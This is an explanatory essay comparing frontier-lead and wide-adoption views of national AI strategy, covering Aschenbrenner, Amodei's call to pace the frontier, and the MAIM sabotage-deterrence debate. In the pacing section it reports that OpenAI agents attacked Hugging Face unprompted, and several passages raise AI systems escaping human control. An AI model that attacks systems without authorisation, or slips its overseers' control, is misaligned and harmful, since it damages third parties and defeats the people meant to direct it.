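# Frontier leads or wide adoption: two views of national AI strategy

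## What do the two views claim, and where do governments stand?

A national AI strategy is a government's set of policies for gaining economic, military or political strength from artificial intelligence (AI). These can include public research funding, limits on what companies may sell abroad, and programmes that bring AI into offices and factories. Governments disagree about which of these matters most because they disagree about where power comes from. One view is that power goes to the country that first has the most capable AI systems. The other is that it goes to the country that uses AI most widely and skilfully, which may take decades.

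The United States and China are the main cases. Segal calls the AI world bipolar in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He reports that in 2024 the United States had forty notable AI models, China fifteen and Europe three.

### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that learns from data. During training, developers adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given time. A frontier lead is how far one country's or company's best models are ahead of a rival's, usually measured in months. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, puts the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the American frontier.

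Compute is the processing capacity that developers need to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from AI chips, specialised processors that do many calculations at once. Very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia, an American company, leads in design, and the most advanced chip factories depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Export controls, which require a government licence to sell listed goods to certain countries, are practical because there are so few suppliers. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023.

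A company that has trained a model can keep the parameters private and charge for access, as most leading American developers do, or it can publish them. Anyone can download, run and adapt such an open-weight model. Many Chinese developers publish their models this way, and users abroad like the price. Chan told the committee that Airbnb, the American lodging company, relies heavily on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for customer service.

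Adoption happens when a person, firm or agency decides to use a technology. Diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption rises and deepens. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays has adopted AI, but diffusion has gone far only when most hospitals have done the same and rearranged their staff and records around the software. A country can therefore report high adoption while its diffusion is still shallow.

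A general-purpose technology is one that most sectors use and that leads to further inventions within them. Electricity is the standard example, since it lit factories and also led engineers to redesign them.

### The two views

The lead-centric view is that national power through AI depends mainly on holding a frontier lead. Its supporters start from the pace of progress. Many leaders of frontier companies believe in scaling laws, under which models improve predictably as developers add data, parameters and compute. Segal writes that if these laws continue to hold, superintelligence, or AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could arrive in three to five years. Progress might also accelerate through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. A country that is ahead when this begins would pull further ahead, and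 the others might never catch up. It could then attack rivals' computer networks or design new weapons before they had anything comparable.

The diffusion-centric view is that national power through AI depends mainly on how widely and how well a country uses it. Its supporters see AI as another general-purpose technology. A new model does little for a factory until the people there have changed their machines, records and habits, and most of the gain comes from that slow work. Rivals meanwhile obtain similar models, so the advantage of being first soon runs out. A country with skilled workers and adaptable firms can keep benefiting from each new model, whoever built it.

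Each view combines a claim about technology with a claim about power, and a prescription follows from the two.

| | Lead-centric view | Diffusion-centric view |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Capability rises fast, and rivals cannot copy the best systems in time | Rivals copy or match new models fairly soon, while full use takes years or decades |
| Power | The first country with a decisive capability can act on it before others respond | Strength builds up where firms, agencies and armies use AI widely and well |
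| Prescription | Build compute, guard the leading models, restrict rivals' access to chips, deter rivals | Train workers, spread affordable models, reform firms and agencies, build resilience |

The policy terms for the last row are nonproliferation and resilience. Nonproliferation limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Resilience is a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover, and its advocates offer it as an alternative to restricting access.

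How easily rivals can copy the technology matters as much as how fast it improves. Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, can find software vulnerabilities that human experts and earlier AI systems had missed. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) warns that such an ability could widen the gap between states "overnight". It also predicts that China will develop comparable technology and that the balance will then shift again. The first judgement favours the lead-centric view, but the second limits that support, especially if Chinese developers catch up quickly.

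They can save time through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has attributed large distillation campaigns to several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek. Chan considers these campaigns serious but thinks distillation can improve a model only so far. He credits much of the Chinese progress to original research, which would continue even if American companies stopped every campaign.

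The importance of a lead depends largely on how long it lasts and how long its holder needs to turn it into power. A six-month lead decides the contest if that is enough time to disable a rival's defences. But if industry needs ten years to reorganise around AI, a rival that gets the same model six months later has lost a twentieth of that time, and may make it up by reorganising faster.

It is also possible to accept one claim and reject another. Someone may expect very fast progress and still doubt that a lead is worth much, because others can copy it quickly. The usual policies can also serve both views. Export controls can slow diffusion as well as protect a lead, because a country needs chips to run models for millions of users as well as to train them. Chan himself recommends a mixture. He wants the United States to keep an edge in frontier models and continue using export controls,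 but he calls the controls "only partial solutions" and would put most of the effort into areas such as energy supply, American open-weight models and compute for university researchers.

### Two confusions of words

In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the US Commerce Department issued a regulation that became known as the AI Diffusion rule. "Diffusion" here meant the movement of chips and models across borders rather than wide adoption, and officials wanted to govern that movement partly to protect the American lead. The rule sorted countries into three groups, capped the number of advanced AI chips that most of them could import, and controlled exports of the parameters of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

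A second, newer confusion comes from Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in official letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. Trump had complained that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. According to the order's text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers exactly the technologies that the existing statute calls artificial intelligence. The law firm Wiley, in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026), summarises the statute's definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. This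 definition is broad enough that it would seem to include an ordinary spam filter.

The marketing professor Jean-Pierre Dubé, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*, doubts that the new name will catch on, because people in the technology industry already use the term for an intellect far beyond the human one. The order has little legal effect for now. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), it changes no statute and places no duty on private parties. The president's science adviser has until late November 2026 to propose a new federal definition, which only Congress could enact. Until then, an American official who claims a lead in "super intelligence" is referring to AI in general and does not necessarily believe that superintelligence in the older sense exists or is near.

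### Where governments stand

The two views roughly match American and Chinese strategy, though less closely when one examines what either government does in detail. Analysts at JPMorganChase describe the American strategy as a bet that frontier capability will bring an unassailable advantage, and the Chinese strategy as a bet that adoption, scale and the use of AI in physical systems will matter more.

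American official language emphasises leading in AI. The order that launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, places the country "in a race for global technology dominance" (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*, 2025). A later order on AI regulation links AI leadership to "dominance across many domains" (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). But the same administration has licensed sales of some AI chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with a strategy of denying a rival compute. The administration also promotes adoption. Trump takes credit for "accelerating responsible AI adoption" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), and another order, also reproduced by Ballotpedia, is meant to increase exports of American AI technology. On the day he ordered agencies to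 replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence", he opened America.gov, a portal where people can ask AI models about government services (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*).

The phrase "American strategy" can also be misleading, because private companies do most of the spending. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of federal money for non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. The concentration on frontier models is largely the choice of a few firms and their investors.

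On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump wants its members to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, and Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high." Their assignment is broader than those remarks suggest and includes cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It also covers resilience, including dangers to banks, power supplies, transport and farming. Under its reported charter, the task force may consider whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches. It has 120 days to report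 to Trump, so its report is due in early February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Some Democrats in Congress object that a task force is no substitute for enforceable safeguards.

Chinese leaders talk more about adoption. They want AI in manufacturing, health care, education and government, and their "AI Plus" initiative serves that purpose. Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. But DeepSeek and Alibaba do speak of reaching AGI. The Chinese state is also pursuing self-sufficiency in chips on a scale that Chan likens to the Manhattan Project. Domestic chips would help with both wide adoption and training frontier models, so this effort fits either view.

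Chan adds that Chinese developers concentrate on efficiency and adoption partly because they lack compute and capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while the four largest American cloud and data-centre companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. A government facing such constraints has good reason to favour diffusion even if it privately thinks the frontier matters more. This makes it harder to infer the Chinese government's beliefs from its policy, which is also little evidence of what it would do with plentiful chips.

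The contrast in language was clear in November 2026 in Shenzhen, where China hosted the yearly summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, given to business leaders on 18 November, Xi (2026) called China a "super-sized innovation testing ground" for technologies such as farm robots, autonomous driving and drone delivery. He was inviting foreign companies to invest, so some salesmanship is to be expected. But he also presented real-world use as a way to improve new technologies as well as to profit from them. If he is right, diffusion may help a country advance at the frontier, and the choice between the two becomes less stark.

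The next day Xi asked the other leaders to "encourage the broad application of AI" and to build an open ecosystem for innovation (Xi, 2026, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the 33rd APEC Economic Leaders' Meeting*). Trump told the same meeting that the United States was "proud to be the world leader" in superintelligence, by which he meant AI. He conceded that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but rejected "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, 2026, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*). Xi had taken the opposite line on international rules a year earlier, when he proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which he said could make AI a "public good" (Dawn, *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*). Open access and shared rules suit a country that trails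 at the frontier and exports inexpensive models, so the proposal fits Chinese interests whichever view Xi holds.

The European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states cannot expect to overtake the two leaders in frontier models soon. Segal writes that they hope spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. He is not sure they are right. If frontier models keep requiring enormous amounts of energy, chips and capital, and begin to improve themselves, these countries could fall further behind the leaders however well they use the AI they have.

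## Why might a lead at the frontier decide who holds power?

Supporters of the lead-centric view expect recursive self-improvement to make even a lead of a few months valuable. The best-known version of the argument is *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, an essay published in June 2024 by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The argument starts with automated research and ends with military dominance, and each step depends on an assumption that a reasonable person could doubt.

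### From automated research to dominance

The argument begins with AI systems that can do the work of AI researchers. Aschenbrenner thought artificial general intelligence was "strikingly plausible" by 2027, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The argument assumes that these systems can do the whole job, including choosing promising questions, writing code and noticing when a result is wrong. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could become at most ten times faster, however fast the machines were.

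Progress then accelerates, because each new model does better research than the last. Aschenbrenner expects about one year between AGI and vastly superhuman AI, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum. This assumes that progress is limited mainly by ideas. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and some experiments take weeks no matter who designs them. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Avi Parrack (2026) estimates that a developer with 3.5 times a rival's compute would do research only about 1.9 times as fast. That is close to a square-root rule, under which a developer needs four times the compute to double its speed. Such diminishing returns would slow the acceleration but not necessarily stop it.

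A lead of months now becomes a large gap in capability, as long as the rival cannot copy the leader's work. But Aschenbrenner thought copying was easy. He called it trivial for China to infiltrate American AI companies, and he believed an insider could explain the most valuable algorithmic ideas in a one-hour call. A government that stole the parameters of an automated researcher could use them to accelerate its own AI research and, if it took fewer precautions, overtake the country it stole from. On his account, a frontier lead is worth little without much better security.

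In the last step, the leader turns the gap into power before the rival catches up. Aschenbrenner's main precedent is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and well-prepared defences, yet the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He argues that superintelligence could compress a century of such progress into less than a decade.

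If progress were ten times faster than usual, a two-year lead would equal about twenty years of ordinary progress, roughly the gap between the coalition and Iraq. A six-month lead would equal only five years. Aschenbrenner also thinks "mere months" could be decisive, but that would require either much faster progress or a weapon that works without new factories, such as hacking that shuts down a rival's armed forces.

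Aschenbrenner even says that the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, with submarine-detecting sensors and swarms of tiny drones that sabotage launchers. This is his most demanding assumption, since a few surviving warheads could still destroy several cities. He grants that unknown limits of science and "many frictions" could slow things down, but doubts that they would protect an army without superintelligence for more than a few years.

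### What a six-month lead is worth

The value of a fixed lead depends on how the pace of progress changes over time. Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart, and a single number could measure capability.

If capability doubles every four months, a leader six months ahead is one and a half doublings ahead, which makes it 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as capable as the follower. That ratio stays the same even as both improve enormously.

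Progress would be faster than this if every improvement also shortened the wait for the next one. A simple formula for such growth is the hyperbola A = 1/(T − t), where A is capability, t is the time in months and T is the date at which the curve becomes vertical. Capability doubles each time the time left before T halves. A follower six months behind has capability 1/(T − t + 6), so the leader's capability is 1 + 6/(T − t) times the follower's.

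| Months before T | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/12 | 1/18 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/7 | 7 |

Until a little over three months before T, the ratio is smaller than it would be under steady doubling. Someone comparing the two developers a year before T would find a modest gap and might conclude that the lead hardly mattered. Nothing can become infinitely capable, so the formula must fail at some point before T, when developers run out of chips, electricity or useful experiments. The lead-centric argument works only if the formula holds until the gap is large.

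If growth slows, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's falls towards 1. For example, if capability rises by one unit every month and the leader is six months ahead, the leader has 12 units and the follower 6 after a year. After five years they have 60 and 54, a difference of 11 per cent.

The lead is six months throughout, so measuring it in months cannot show on its own whether the leader is pulling away. Under hyperbolic growth, a follower that cut its delay to three months by copying would face a capability ratio of 4 rather than 7 one month before T. Capability ratios also do not translate directly into power, since a model that is seven times better at research does not make an army seven times stronger.

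### From an essay to official proposals

The argument reached Congress within months. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in defence purchasing, so that suppliers would have to fill those orders first. It defined AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what others call superintelligence.

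The commissioners reasoned that a lead in technologies with first-mover advantages would tip the balance of power, but whether AI is such a technology is disputed. Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, reported that the commission offered no specific investment strategy. They also quoted a defence of the idea that appealed to "countries that are first to exploit periods of rapid technological change". The word "exploit" fits the case for a frontier lead poorly, because a country can be the first to exploit a technology that another country invented, and proponents of the diffusion-centric view argue much the same.

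In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones in some respects and cost less to train. Some people concluded that restricting China's chips had failed or no longer mattered. Dario Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that R1 relied on a new kind of training that nobody had yet spent much on, so small sums brought large gains and several companies could reach similar results for a while. He expected companies with more chips to pull ahead again once the method cost hundreds of millions of dollars. He also argued that greater efficiency would not reduce the need for chips, because developers put every saving into smarter models.

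To explain scaling, Amodei imagined a model that costs $1 million to train and solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, another that costs $10 million and solves 40 per cent, and a third that costs $100 million and solves 60 per cent. On these invented figures, each tenfold increase in spending adds twenty percentage points, so scaling alone would keep a richer developer ahead by only a steady distance. Amodei's case for a growing lead relied on AI systems that help to build smarter ones. These might allow the United States to turn "a temporary lead" into a durable advantage, though he called this only a possibility.

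He expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and require millions of chips. If China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, with only the United States and its allies holding such systems. If China could get them, the world would be "bipolar", and he feared that China might then take a commanding lead, because it could direct more talent and capital to military uses and has a large industrial base. He thus concedes a good deal to the diffusion-centric view. If both countries had equally good models, the one that used them better would hold power, so the United States needs a frontier lead partly to make up for a weakness in using them.

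President Trump has made this claim himself, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). His government has not acted quite as Aschenbrenner expected of a government that believes this. Philipp Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of the 2024 forecasts, rates those about computing and energy as more convincing than those about politics, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls do not fit the predicted turn to security. This matters because the last step of the argument requires a state to turn a company's lead into national power.

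### A lead as time to slow down

A country can also use its lead to be cautious. Aschenbrenner wanted the leader to be able to "cash in" some of it, for instance by pausing for six months in the middle of the acceleration to make sure people could still control the systems. He thought a two-year lead would allow such a pause, but with a lead of only two months, fear of the rival would rule it out.

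This use of a lead became a practical question in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Amodei believed that recursive self-improvement was beginning across the industry. He was also alarmed that, over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being asked to. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then having companies in democracies agree on limits, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Training would continue throughout. He thought that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

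But he wrote that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He therefore wanted the lead to be as large as possible. To that end, he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

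If the leader stops, a follower six months behind catches up in six months, whatever the shape of the curve. If the leader goes at half speed, the follower takes a year to catch up, but the leader still gains only six months in total. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind. That is well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from a bigger lead. His company, Anthropic, aims for a lead of 12 to 24 months in its policy paper *2028* (2026).

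Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, replied in ChinaTalk that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. On a visit to Washington, several people told her that stricter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead was far enough. She concluded from the policies on offer that the real answer was "the larger, the better". A government that thinks this way will never consider its lead large enough to slow down.

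Qian attributes the problem more to anxiety than to measurement. Chinese models have stayed months behind, she writes, but people keep finding other reasons to think that China is about to win. One is that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Aschenbrenner expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and thought China could outbuild the United States. Qian answers that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and that electricity is of little use to a developer without advanced chips and memory. Another reason is that prominent researchers have returned to China. But of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent excuse for not regulating the speed of AI development.

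Qian is right about the missing threshold, although some people have named numbers. Aschenbrenner puts a healthy lead at two years, but only as an illustration. Anthropic calls a lead of one to two years "enormously advantageous", which is a reason to want one but does not tell a government when it can start to slow down. Even an agreed number of months might not settle the matter, because, as Parrack points out, China could erase much or all of the lead overnight by stealing models or algorithmic secrets. A country with a short lead and good security may be better placed to slow down than one with a long lead and poor security.

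Slowing down may also shrink the lead by less than the simple sum suggests, because the follower's speed depends partly on the leader's. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride behind another rider to face less wind. These developers learn from American models through distillation, copy methods that others have tested, and buy training data after the price has fallen. If American companies held back each new model for six more months of safety tests, their rivals would have about six months' less progress to learn from, and the gap might barely change. Limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the lead more, though probably not erase it. These estimates rest on thin evidence, and they matter most if China cannot easily replace what it now learns from American models.

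Parrack thinks the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which matters more than a few months' lead in research. A developer with that much more compute could match Chinese research with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and running AI for the economy and the armed forces. He calls his analysis preliminary, and it depends on China remaining short of chips. It is also partly in line with the diffusion-centric view, since much of the benefit comes from using more AI while the frontier advances more slowly.

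### How quickly can a country use its lead?

A lead of any size has to be used before it runs out. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slightly better model leads to military domination, and why the argument leaves out factories, energy, alliances and logistics.

Software offers the best case that a lead can be put to use quickly. Anthropic claims that a state could take "weeks, not years" to deploy a new ability to find vulnerabilities or guide drone swarms. Its evidence includes its own model, Mythos. With early access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. The Firefox case shows how fast a lead can become useful, but the lead helped a defender. Those bugs will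 stay fixed when other countries have similar models, which makes a later attack harder.

Weapons and factories take longer. The coalition that defeated Iraq had spent years buying its guided weapons and training crews to use them, so the Gulf War is evidence for the value of technology that an army already uses well. But slowness alone does not cancel a lead. If two countries both need two years to field a new weapon, the one that starts six months earlier will have it to itself for six months, unless its rival can field the weapon at least six months faster. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both credit China with the industrial capacity that might make this possible, and Anthropic accepts that faster adoption could outweigh a deficit in models. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, concludes in GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* that the United States has to stay ahead and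 also use its lead for national security.

A six-month monopoly on a weapon is decisive only if a government is willing to use it or can convincingly threaten to. Against a nuclear power, that would mean risking its own cities on a system untested in war. The government would also have to trust the system. Bauschard asks why the United States should expect to remain in control of an AI powerful enough to make factories and alliances irrelevant, and the attack on Hugging Face is some reason to take the question seriously. Any delay for testing or building gives rivals time to copy the model, repair their networks or try to sabotage the project.

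## Would rival states sabotage a race to superintelligence?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that rivals would sabotage any country that tried to win the race outright. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. Like advocates of a frontier lead, they believe that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, which is why they oppose an open race. They argue that a government that expects to lose everything if its rival wins will act before that happens. It would also have reason to attack if it thought the rival might lose control of a superintelligence it built. On this reasoning, a crash programme like the one the U.S.-China commission proposed would put its own data centres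 in danger.

The strategy has three parts. Nonproliferation is meant to keep advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the military, which leaves room for wide adoption. Deterrence applies to the great powers, and the three men call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

### How the deterrent would work

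Each government has to be able to watch its rival's frontier projects. It can count chips and data centres, follow what leading scientists do, and spy on companies. It is looking above all for an "intelligence recursion". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) use this term in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, to mean fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation. Research in which AI only assists people would not count.

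A government that sees a rival racing to superintelligence can start by spying on the project, then escalate to covert interference with training, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centres. At the extreme, it could attack targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the rival a chance to stop.

In theory, both sides then hold back. Neither wants to spend billions on a project the other will probably wreck, or to risk a war by attacking an ordinary AI service. They can still develop AI, but more slowly and in view of each other. Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are already exposed enough for this to work, because the data centres are so large and hot that they are hard to hide underground, and security at most companies is lax. To keep the arrangement stable, they want governments to discuss which projects would provoke sabotage, allow inspections,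 and avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that a rival panics.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each side could survive a first strike and still destroy the attacker. Retaliation under MAD follows an attack, but under MAIM a state acts before its rival has harmed it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare such pre-emptive action to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

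Wildeford and Delaney both worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Their April 2025 essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, lists seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. They doubt that MAIM has any of the seven to the same degree.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The enemy launches missiles | A rival's project begins to look threatening |
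| Visibility | Defenders can see missiles coming | Outsiders struggle to judge an AI system, and a rival may hide it |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | Victims may be unable to trace sabotage |
| Surviving a first blow | Enough weapons survive to retaliate | Nobody knows what would survive an AI-enabled attack |
| Effect of the response | Devastation is nearly certain | The project may recover or move |
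| Control | Weapons do nothing until someone launches them | An AI system might escape control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Few officials think in these terms yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test because their threat is to stop a project, which does not require weapons that survive an attack. The threat can also work without attribution, since a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back whoever the saboteur might be. But they also want early, mild attacks to serve as a warning that a rival has gone too far, and an anonymous attack is a poor warning because the victim may not know whose limit it crossed, or may mistake the damage for an accident.

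Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, an American research organisation, objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Mazarr argues that the Cold War did not become open war because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas under MAIM both sides stand ready to strike first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a nuclear first strike that has probability π of disarming the enemy. If the strike succeeds, the attacker gains V. If it fails, the attacker suffers damage D. Either way, the strike has a fixed cost I. It is worth launching only if its expected payoff is positive, which requires V to exceed (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If the chance of success is one in ten and the fixed cost is negligible, the gain must be more than nine times the damage. As the enemy's ability to retaliate becomes more secure,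 π approaches zero and the required gain rises without limit.

In the same model's version of a race to AGI, the condition no longer depends on D. A country that waits is no safer, because its rival can cause the same catastrophe, so even a terrible risk gives neither side a reason to wait. The model is about deploying AGI first and leaves out sabotage, but it suggests that sabotage would have to threaten a loss that a country could avoid by waiting. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states that can each race or pause, and calculates how large the losses from racing must be before a pause serves a state's own interest. A credible threat of sabotage could push the losses past that point.

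### Seeing the danger in time

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that governments can see enough of their rivals' AI progress for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres are easy to count but reveal little about better algorithms, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. A breakthrough might come faster than spies can report it, and the work is spread over many companies and sites. A spy with enough access to judge a project could also steal from it, so the country being watched has good reason to shut everyone out.

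A government that misses a real bid for dominance may have no second chance to stop it, while one that mistakes a national cloud-computing scheme for such a bid may start a war by attacking it. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose that one large project in twenty is a real bid, and that intelligence agencies flag 90 per cent of the real bids and 10 per cent of the harmless projects. Out of a thousand projects, they would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects. If a government attacked every flagged project, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless ones.

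Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve visibility. They are right that governments would be afraid in any case, but a doctrine that treats sabotage as a normal response makes it easier to act on a false alarm. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

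*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the threat of sabotage to persuade a rival to accept inspections. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis calls this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish something that it needs inspections to see. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, published the essay, but the views are his own.) A government could threaten other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but he thinks states would resist this as blackmail.

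Even with good intelligence, a state has to decide when a rival's project has gone too far. AI already speeds up the work of human researchers, and each new model may do a little more of that work. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps so small that none seems worth a war. When Amodei saw recursive self-improvement beginning in September 2026, fully autonomous research might have been months or years away, and a foreign agency would have had trouble telling which.

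Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent can work without a precise red line. American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. A nationwide blackout would also be obvious to everyone, whereas a company can automate its research in secret.

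Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors could check these more easily than a model's abilities. But an early line would also restrict harmless uses, since hospitals and factories that adopt AI need chips too. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support earlier limits if autonomous research proved too close to superintelligence to leave time for a response.

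### Would sabotage do more than delay?

Sabotage may not stop a determined developer, because one that discovers interference with a training run can go back to an earlier copy of the model. Abecassis points out that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Chips spread across many buildings under different operators would be even harder to disable. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that frontier projects rely on a few enormous sites and on supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years.

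According to the RAND commentary, a country loses its project whether it gives the project up to avoid sabotage or rivals sabotage it. If the loss is the same either way, a government that badly wants superintelligence might as well try. The threat of sabotage deters that government only if a failed attempt leaves it worse off than stopping would, for example through wasted money or retaliation.

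Abecassis explains this with two standard ideas from deterrence theory. Deterrence by denial means persuading an opponent that its plan will fail, while deterrence by punishment means persuading it that even a successful plan would bring it more harm than benefit. He thinks sabotage is too unreliable for denial, so MAIM would probably have to rely on punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would be more dangerous for everyone.

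Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage is useful even if it does not stop a project. The rival has to spend research money on protection, and if it continues anyway, it reveals its intentions. Delay also matters more when leads are short. With Chinese developers only months behind, sabotage that delayed American work by about half a year could erase the lead.

Both sides can do this, however. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly, though he admits that the sample is small. Such a slowdown might provide some of the time that Amodei wants for safety research, but it would not settle who wins. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts this mutual slowdown in favour of deterrence but doubts that it can last, because better defences may make covert sabotage impossible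 and leave only missile strikes.

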